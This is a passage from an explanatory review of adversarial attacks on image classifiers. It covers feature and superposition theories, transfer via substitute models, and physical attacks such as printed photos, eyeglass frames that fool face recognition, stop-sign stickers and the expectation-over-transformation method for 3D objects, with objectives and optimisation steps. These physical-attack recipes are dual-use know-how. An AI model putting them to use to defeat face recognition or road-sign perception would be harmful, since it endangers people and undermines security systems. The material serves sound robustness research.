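| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a wrong label fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the new label depends on the class, every cat might be relabeled "deer". A classifier that learned what cats look like from this set would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. The actual score was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the perturbations contain patterns that also help to identify ordinary deer.

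Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They used an adversarially trained network, one whose training includes adversarial examples made against it as it learns. They adjusted the pixels of unrelated photographs until this network's last internal layer responded to each as it did to a chosen training image. A new classifier trained on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks far better than one trained on the original training images. Because only the data had changed, the data must account for part of the vulnerability.

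In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. When the labels are random, even a slight push towards "cat" makes catlike shapes a little more common among the images labelled "cat". Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, the Restricted ImageNet score.) When trained on the set with labels fixed by class, the classifier reached only 6.8%, below chance, so he found no sign of leakage there.

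Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned, and that the same thing happens in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that this supports their case, because the second network can learn something useful from the first one's errors only if those errors reflect patterns that hold for ordinary photographs.

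Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He changed PGD so that each step lowered the sum of the attacked network's loss for the wrong label and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label. The resulting images fooled the attacked network but not the others. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment, with labels fixed by class. Training on his images gave 2.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for standard PGD images with the same limit on perturbation size.

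Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They say they meant that standard attacks exploit useful features, not that all adversarial examples come from them, and that repairing a network's other faults will therefore not remove the problem. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, and Nakkiran's results are compatible with it.

### More features than dimensions

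Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer describes an image with a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. The final description in ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, has 512 numbers, so at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, although there are 1,000 labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually causes little trouble because few features are present in any one image.

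A small example shows how an attacker could exploit the overlap. Suppose a layer has two numbers for three labels and stores evidence for A as (1, 0), for B as (0, 1) and for C as (0.6, 0.8). To score a label, the network multiplies each of the layer's numbers by the label's corresponding number and adds the results. An image with one unit of evidence for A scores 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C. If the attacker adds evidence for C, C wins only after more than one unit, when it is the best-supported label. But C also wins if the attacker instead adds slightly more than half a unit of evidence for B, although the image contains no evidence for C.

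In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet-18, so their evidence there is less direct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate a layer's numbers into distinct features. In the network's last stage, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary images and 351 for images altered with PGD. An attack on many overlapping features would produce such an increase, but a perturbed image might also activate more features for other reasons.

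Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack from a network's weights and compared it with the one PGD found, using an artificial task in which the correct label is the one with the most evidence. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. When the layer had one number for each class, the classes' directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

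The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and used the overlaps in that layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two numbers to represent the ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 58.7%. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary.

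*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation with the one based on features by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces the overlap. Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in a network that does not.

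### What the explanations predict about transfer

If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits for a maxout network and showing them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the model compared with it both made a mistake, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network chose it 54.3% of the time. The linear classifier agreed more often, as predicted, but 54.3% is high for a network so far from linear. They attribute it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, though it may also be that some digits look alike. They acknowledge that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

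According to Ilyas and colleagues, attacks transfer when two networks rely on similar non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. But five designs are a small sample, and similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

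Nakkiran's experiment is a better test because he changed the attack itself. Standard PGD examples and his own both fooled the original network more than 98% of the time, but the standard ones transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time and his only 0.8%. Suppressing transfer also removed the useful patterns, as the feature explanation predicts.

If superposition is responsible, attacks should transfer better between networks whose overlapping features are arranged in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their artificial task by controlling which features tended to appear together. When the features were independent, each training run produced a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred between runs. Linking the features in pairs raised this to 33%, and correlations that fixed the whole arrangement raised it to 98%. In their photograph classifiers,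 the overlaps were similar from one training run to the next, as transfer would require, but the transfer rates above come from the much simpler artificial task.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that changes to a model's input can transfer to another model, but changes made directly to its internal numbers do not unless the two models' internal directions are sufficiently aligned. The same theory could explain this. Two networks might store the same features with the same overlaps, but with the whole arrangement rotated. Stevinson and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, the best change to the input is then identical for both networks. But a change to one network's internal numbers would point in the wrong direction in the other.

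### Substitute models and ensembles

Someone who makes an object to fool a camera may not have access to the model behind it, or even be able to see its outputs, so they have to design the object to fool a substitute model. The substitute might be a public network trained for a similar task or, if the attacker can query the target, a network trained on the target's outputs, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment.

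*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations transfer well between closely related designs, such as a small and a large version of the same network. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design may not find a closely related substitute, so it is better to use one whose perturbations work on many networks. Adversarial training, which makes a network harder to attack, can also make it a better substitute for attacking others. Adversarially trained networks tend to respond to broader, more meaningful parts of an image, whereas ordinary networks often respond to small details that another network may ignore.

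An attacker can also design a perturbation against several substitutes at once, a group known as an ensemble. With K substitutes and a target label l, the aim is to:

minimise [loss₁(x + r, l) + … + loss_K(x + r, l)] / K, with r inside the budget

PGD works as before, using the average of the K gradients. The parts that the networks share add up, while the parts peculiar to each network tend to cancel, much as random signs did in the calculation with 150,528 inputs. Summed over ten substitutes, the shared parts reach ten times their size in one network, while unrelated parts typically reach only about three times theirs.

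Nakkiran used an ensemble for the opposite purpose, to prevent transfer. He made his images harmless to ten networks, and they were almost always harmless to newly trained networks too, which shows how well a few networks can represent others. However, all the networks had the same design and training data, and an attacker can't assume that the network in an unknown camera shares these with their own.

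Defenders can average several models too, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that this helped little. They combined twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against only one.

A failed transfer attack is also only weak evidence that the target is safe. In tests on detectors of faked faces, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on the pairing of substitute and target. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose the wrong substitute. Larger perturbations transfer more often, as they did in the 2013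 digit experiments, and someone who prints a pattern can usually use a larger one because it does not have to be invisible.

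## The first printed attacks, 2016 to 2017

Before 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks gave them the altered image as a file. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether changes too faint to notice would still fool a network after the image was printed and photographed. Many did, although nobody had designed them to withstand that process.

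### What printing and photographing do to a faint pattern

A printer can produce only some of the colours a file can specify. It also has only a few inks, so it makes intermediate shades by dithering, or placing small dots of ink with bare paper between them. A change of a few brightness levels becomes a slight change in the dots. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on printed ballots, notes that Kurakin and colleagues did not consider this effect.

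Printing also changes the colours. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed and scanned perturbations and measured an average error of 22.9 per pixel. The faint changes that had fooled their face-recognition network as digital images averaged 1.7. Even an error much larger than the perturbation may not destroy it. If the printer makes the whole picture 20 levels darker, a pixel that was 2 levels brighter than its neighbour is still about 2 levels brighter. Errors that vary from one pixel to the next do more harm because they can change that difference.

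Across a room, distance shrinks the pattern, a slanted view squeezes it, and the lighting changes its brightness and contrast, while the air has almost no effect. The lens then blurs neighbouring points, and each sensor pixel averages the light from a small area. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate this loss of detail for a decal on a vehicle roof, 2 metres wide and 256 pixels across. At the height where each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm, or about seven decal pixels in each direction, the camera pixel records only the average of about 50 decal pixels.

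Averaging removes fine patterns first. If a checkerboard pattern makes alternate pixels 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker, and each camera pixel covers a two-by-two block, the changes cancel completely. If the same changes come in blocks 20 pixels wide, most camera pixels fall inside a single block and record the full 8-level change.

The camera's sensor also adds noise. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared frames of an unchanged scene from a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, and found that most pixels differed from one frame to the next. Finally, the camera's software adjusts the colours and usually compresses the image, which discards more fine detail. This processing differs between cameras, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites evidence that the differences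 strongly affect how reliably a patch works.

### Printed photographs seen through a phone

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with three methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The "basic iterative" method works like PGD, with steps of one brightness level. The "least-likely class" method takes the same small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog. The budgets ranged from 2 to 16 levels out of 255.

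The researchers printed clean and altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone, pointed roughly straight at the paper in normal indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop out the images. Each combination of attack method and limit on pixel changes had its own set of 102 randomly chosen images.

To measure the damage, Kurakin and colleagues took the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The "destruction rate" is the share of these that the network got right again once it saw the printed version. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of attacks that survived:

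| Method | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Least-likely class | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

The method that did best on files did worst on paper, as the network's accuracy at a budget of 16 shows:

| Method | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of clean prints |
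|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which work only if many pixels keep exactly the right values relative to one another. The fast method takes a single step, so it cannot make such fine adjustments and produces a coarser, stronger pattern.

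They also ran the test with only those images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. The share of attacks that survived printing rose to 94.9% for the fast method at a budget of 16, but it fell from 59.6% to 40.0% for the basic iterative method, apparently because the high confidence came from the same fine adjustments that printing destroys.

In separate tests on 1,000 image files, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

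The survival rates overstate the success of the weakest attacks, because the network also misclassified 20% to 36% of the photos of clean prints. At a budget of 16, the fast method lowered accuracy on photos by 43 percentage points compared with clean prints. The least-likely-class method at a budget of 2 lowered it by only 3 points, so most of the 17.9% of its images that survived may be ones the network would have misclassified anyway. The destruction rate also counts any wrong label as a survival, so it does not measure how often the network gave the label the attacker chose.

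Better-designed attacks can work on paper with much fainter patterns. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with six photographs, a colour laser printer and a newer phone. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 8 made the classifier mislabel all six files, but the classifier labelled three of them correctly once they were printed. Xu and colleagues then printed and photographed the images after every step, calculated the gradient from the photo, and applied it to the file. This works if brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photo, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. After twelve steps, the classifier mislabelled all six prints, even with a budget of 4. The sample was tiny, and the attackers could use the same printer and camera throughout.

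### Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition

Sharif and colleagues could not repaint a face in exact shades, so they allowed color changes of any strength but confined them to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The wearer aimed to be misidentified either as anyone else ("dodging") or as one particular person ("impersonation").

They designed each pattern on 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer at once. At each step, they also shifted the frames at random by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on the nose. For impersonation, the pattern r had to:

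minimise [sum of loss(x + r, target) over all photographs x] + 0.15 × TV(r) + 0.25 × NPS(r)

The second term, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to capture accurately. Each pixel contributes the square root of the sum of its squared differences from the neighbour below and the neighbour to the right, and TV(r) is the total over all pixels. A pixel that matches both neighbours adds 0, and one that differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Smooth patches of colour are therefore penalised less than speckle, and they also look more like a deliberate design for a pair of glasses.

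The third term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. If p₁ to pₖ are the printable colours, the score of a pixel with colour c is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(c) = |c − p₁| × |c − p₂| × … × |c − pₖ|

If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 would score 0.6 × 0 = 0, a pixel of 0.7 would score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and a pure white pixel would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

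To find the printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range, photographed it, and reduced the photo's colours from at least 10,000 to 30 representative ones. They also recorded how each requested colour printed. If a value of 0.6 printed as 0.5, they could request 0.6 wherever the pattern needed 0.5.

Shrestha and colleagues write that the score relies on a fixed reference palette rather than a measurement of the printer. This is unfair to Sharif and colleagues, who did measure their printer's colours, though Shrestha and colleagues are also describing later studies that use a generic colour list. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that both penalties are still common. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses a simpler score that replaces the product with a plain distance. When Shrestha and colleagues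 limited a digital decal to colours they had measured on their own printer, it became more effective against some models and less effective against others.

Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents each to print, and tested them on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence reached a threshold that a careful operator might set (0.85 and 0.90 for the two networks).

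| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against the smaller network, wearer C never dodged recognition with the standard frames and needed a larger pair that covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspected this was because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photos, so the network associated glasses with him.

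Sharif and colleagues compared the patterned frames with photos of the same people without glasses, which does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing frames. If glasses alone can push the network towards one person, some of the dodging may have had little to do with the pattern. When the researchers tried digital dodging on a commercial face-recognition service, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several images. The impersonations are better evidence that the pattern mattered, because odd-looking glasses would be unlikely to make the network identify wearer A as John Malkovich in every photo by chance.

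The conditions were also easy. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved only slightly. Sharif and colleagues thought these conditions realistic for a door inside a building but not for a street camera. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later reported more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), and Cohen and Sharif adapted such attacks to near-infrared cameras in *Accessorize in the Dark*.

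### Stickers on a stop sign

A driver approaches a road sign from far away, and the attacker cannot choose the light, the angle or the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for these conditions. They photographed real signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and added variety on the computer by cropping the photos and changing their brightness and shape. A single perturbation r then had to work across the whole collection:

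minimise λ × ‖M × r‖ + NPS(r) + average of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M × r), target) over the images xᵢ

The mask M is a grid with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background and gives the stickers their shape. Tᵢ moves, turns and resizes the perturbation to match the sign in image i, and λ sets the penalty on the perturbation's magnitude. The averaging is closely related to expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used for the turtle.

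The position of the mask affected how well the attack worked, so Eykholt and colleagues began with a mask that covered the whole sign. To find the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable, they penalised the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 size), which favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those areas and optimised again, penalising the L2 size instead. This produced a few black and white rectangles that a passer-by might take for graffiti or street art.

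They tested the signs on two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. They wanted the classifiers to label the signs as speed-limit signs.

| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Still photos | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
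| Stickers shaped like graffiti words | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photos covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). The steepest angle, 60 degrees, was at 5 feet, and every photo beyond 20 feet was head-on. For the driving test, a phone on a car filmed the sign, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away. The car drove on a straight track at up to 20 miles an hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The American classifier correctly labelled every unaltered sign in the same tests, so the alterations caused its errors. The German classifier correctly labelled 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 stop-sign images.

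The American classifier was small. It had to assign every image one of 17 sign labels, and its accuracy on its test set was 91%. Some of its errors were also by small margins. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. But the method also worked on Inception v3, which has 1,000 labels. One sticker made it label a microwave oven as a phone in 90% of photos, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4%, though at shorter distances.

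A more serious limit is that Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every image by hand, to match the images they had used to design the stickers. When they cropped less carefully, keeping at least most of the sign in view, the American classifier gave a wrong label 90% of the time and the target label 70% of the time. A car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene, and the experiment did not include one.

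### Lu and colleagues' objection

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, appeared in July 2017, the same month as the first version of the sticker paper. It argued that a perturbation works only over a small range of distances and angles. An approaching car would misread the sign in a few frames and read it correctly in the others, so a majority vote over recent frames would give the right answer.

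They started with photos of stop signs taken from a car and altered 100 of them to fool a YOLO detector, using the fast method, an iterative version and the L-BFGS search from 2013. They altered another 30 to fool a traffic-sign classifier. The budget for the fast and iterative methods was 51 levels out of 255, large enough to be plainly visible. They printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and recorded how often the YOLO detector found a stop sign:

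| Print | Made for detector, 0.5 m | Made for detector, 1.5 m | Made for classifier, 0.5 m | Made for classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | 67% | 30% |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 67% | 34% |

The iterative attack on the detector fits their argument best. It more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. But the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to prevent. The fast attack made for the classifier became stronger with distance, cutting detections from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarser pattern, which remains visible from further away. The test used only 30 signs, so detections fell from about nine to two, but the result shows that distance does not always protect the detector.

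They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They give no frame count that could be compared with the 84.8% from the sticker test. Their evidence on angles comes from one small experiment, in which the detector mistook an altered sign for a toilet from one angle at about 20 cm. They call for a fuller test.

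Every attack in the study developed its pattern on a single fixed image, without varying distance or angle. Lu and colleagues also admit that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it tried to change all of the detector's outputs, including box coordinates, when lowering its confidence in "stop sign" would have been enough. Their results are good evidence that an attacker cannot print an ordinary adversarial image and expect it to fool a moving camera, but weak evidence about patterns designed for movement. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers would have fooled a majority vote over the frames from their car, at least when the sign was neatly cropped. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make an example that works from most viewpoints.

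OpenAI responded within five days with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one picture of a cat by 0.2% undid the attack. But its researchers had also printed a picture of a kitten that a classifier mistook for a monitor or desktop computer from several angles and distances.

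The kitten fooled a classifier, so it did not settle whether physical attacks could fool detectors. In October 2017, Lu's group reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the stop-sign stickers did not fool standard detectors. Two months later, the group's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* presented patterns that did.

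## Averaging over viewpoints: the 3D-printed turtle

Anish Athalye, an MIT doctoral student also working at OpenAI, wrote OpenAI's reply to Lu and colleagues. In the same month, July 2017, he and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever posted the first version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* online, which dealt only with flat pictures. By the end of October, Athalye had rewritten it with Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok to cover solid objects, including the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The final version appeared in 2018 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper's method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for a single alteration with the best average effect over many random views.

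### Random views instead of a fixed set

In the July version, Athalye and colleagues compared three ways to make Inception v3 label a picture of a tabby cat "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1× to 5×. They altered only the part of the picture around the cat and changed no pixel value by more than 0.05. Ordinary PGD produced a picture that worked only at 1×. They then attacked five copies of the classifier together, each of which enlarged the picture by a different factor (1, 2, 3, 4 or 5) before classifying it. The new picture worked at those five zoom levels but failed between them. EOT, which draws new zoom levels at random from the whole range at each step, produced a picture that worked throughout the range.

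A search over a fixed set of views can find a pattern that works only for those views. Choosing views at random prevents this, because a pattern that works only at a zoom of exactly 2 fails when the next zoom is 2.37.

Sharif and colleagues had designed their eyeglass frames using a fixed set of photographs, and Eykholt and colleagues had done the same for their stop-sign stickers, although both groups added some variation by computer. Athalye and colleagues object that the sticker method requires an attacker to take and prepare many photographs for every new target. They also see no clear way to extend it to solid objects, because the colours on a curved surface have no simple relation to the pixels in a photo. They used a renderer instead, a program that computes a picture of a 3D model from any camera position.

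EOT changes one picture or object so that it fools a classifier in many views. A "universal" perturbation is instead a single change that fools a classifier when added to almost any picture. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were no more naturally resistant to changes of view than ordinary ones.

### What the search maximises

For a solid object, let x be the original texture, the colour pattern on its surface, and x′ the altered one. A random transformation t turns the texture into the picture that the classifier receives. It covers the object's pose, the background and, for objects that the researchers meant to print, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. The search has to:

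maximise [average of log P(target | t(x′))] − λ × [average of D(t(x′), t(x))]

Both averages are over random choices of t. P(target | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's label in one view. Its logarithm is the negative of the loss for that label, so raising the probability lowers the loss.

The logarithm gives most weight to views in which the attack is failing badly. Raising the target's probability in one view from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to its logarithm, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1. A pattern that is almost certain to succeed from the front therefore gains little from further improvement there.

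D measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view. Athalye and colleagues compute it in LAB, a colour space with one number for lightness and two for colour, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Distances between red, green and blue values are a poor measure of this, because people notice some colour changes more easily than others. The comparison uses the rendered pictures rather than the textures, so a change to a part of the surface that few views show adds little to the penalty.

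The constant λ sets how much a visible change lowers a texture's total score. Suppose one texture has an average log-probability of −0.05 and an average colour difference of 0.4, while a fainter one has −0.30 and 0.1. If λ is 1, the totals are −0.45 and −0.40, so the fainter texture scores higher. Lowering λ to 0.5 changes the totals to −0.25 and −0.35, so the stronger texture scores higher. In the October version, the researchers tried four preset values of λ for each combination of simulated object and target label. They did not set a fixed limit on the perturbation for these objects, so the size of the change depended on λ and on how hard the target was to reach.

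### One step of the search

Nobody can compute an average over every possible view, so the method estimates it from a random batch. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which means that the views can be handled separately and combined at the end. For the solid objects, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw 40 random transformations, each with its own pose and background, and for objects to be printed its own lighting, noise and colour errors.
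2. Render the object with the current texture under each transformation.
3. Run the classifier on the 40 pictures and calculate the log-probability of the target and the colour penalty for each.
4. Use backpropagation to find how each texture colour affects each result, and average the 40 gradients.
5. Move the texture a small distance in the direction of the average gradient.
6. Clip any colour value below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.

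The next step uses newly sampled views. If the 40 views are independent, averaging them reduces the random error in the gradient to about a sixth of that from a single view. The same approach works against defences that alter each input at random, because an attacker can include those alterations among the transformations.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye demonstrates the loop on a flat picture of a cat, with "guacamole" as the target. He first attacks a single view, changing each pixel by at most 2/255, or two brightness levels. After 100 steps the loss is 0.009, which corresponds to a 99% probability for guacamole. But the attack fails when he turns the picture by 22.5 degrees.

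He then averages over ten random rotations at each step, of up to 45 degrees in either direction, and raises the budget to 8/255. After 300 steps the loss is 0.002, and the classifier still gives "guacamole" with high confidence at 22.5 degrees. The loss fluctuates along the way, rising from 0.0035 at step 200 to 0.0066 at step 250, partly because each step uses different rotations and some are harder than others.

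Athalye chose both budgets for the demonstration, so they are not evidence that tolerance to rotation requires a perturbation four times as large. The tutorial also clips every value to within the budget after each step, whereas in the work on solid objects the turtle's texture could take any valid colour, with larger changes penalised more.

### Why a rendered view has a simple gradient

The fourth step requires the slope of the result with respect to each colour on the object. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the slopes with respect to the pixels of the rendered picture, but the attacker controls the texture, not those pixels. A standard renderer does not compute the slopes of the pixels with respect to the texture's colours.

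Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by noticing that the pose and shape of the object determine which part of the texture each pixel shows. The colours do not affect this. For a fixed pose, they can therefore use the renderer to find the position on the texture that corresponds to each pixel, and then compute the picture as:

picture = Mx + b

Here x is the list of texture colours, M is a table of weights for how much each texture colour contributes to each pixel, and b contains the background.

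Take a grey texture with three values, x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4, and a picture with four pixels. From one camera position, the first pixel shows a background of brightness 0.9, and x₃ is out of sight on the far side of the object. The pixels are:

pixel 1 = 0.9

pixel 2 = x₁ = 0.2

pixel 3 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0.4

pixel 4 = x₂ = 0.6

Suppose that the slopes of the target's log-probability with respect to these pixels are 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.5. Each texture value inherits the slopes of the pixels in which it appears, multiplied by its weight in each:

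slope for x₁ = (1 × 0.1) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −0.1

slope for x₂ = (0.5 × −0.4) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.3

slope for x₃ = 0

To make the target more probable in this view, the attacker darkens x₁ and brightens x₂. Brightening the background would also help, but the attacker does not control it. The slope for x₃ is zero here, but it will be nonzero in views from the other side. Each random pose has its own M, and averaging the slopes over many poses covers the whole surface.

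M is large, but most of its entries are zero. Inception v3 takes a picture 299 pixels square, which has 268,203 numbers. For a colour texture 1,000 pixels square, M would have about 800 billion entries. If each number in the picture combines at most four texture values, only about a million entries are nonzero, and a computer can store and multiply just these.

The researchers modelled lighting and colour errors as random multiplications and additions, which keep the relation linear until a value reaches 0 or 1. They did not model lamps, shadows or reflections between surfaces. The method also relies on a fixed shape, because if the attacker could bend the object, M would change and the picture would no longer be a linear function of what the attacker controls.

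### More views require a larger change

A change that helps in one view may do harm in another. Suppose that an attacker can change two areas of a texture by a and b, and that the target label wins a view if its score there is at least 0.5. The scores are:

first view: 2a − b

second view: 2b − a

An attacker who considers only the first view raises a and lowers b as far as possible. Averaging the two scores gives (a + b) / 2, so the attacker raises both a and b instead.

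| Largest change | Designed for | a | b | First view | Second view | Views fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First view | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.4 | First view | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 | Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 of 2 |

With changes of up to 1, averaging reduces the score in the first view from 3 to 1 but also fools the classifier in the second view. With changes of up to 0.4, averaging fails in both views, although the design for a single view still works in one. The smallest change that fools the classifier in the first view alone is 0.17. Fooling it in both views requires 0.5, because the two conditions together mean that a + b must be at least 1.

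The last two rows also show that a higher average score does not always mean more views fooled. At 0.4, averaging raises the mean score from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the number of views fooled from one to none. Similarly, EOT maximises an average log-probability, but its designers report adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier chooses the target label.

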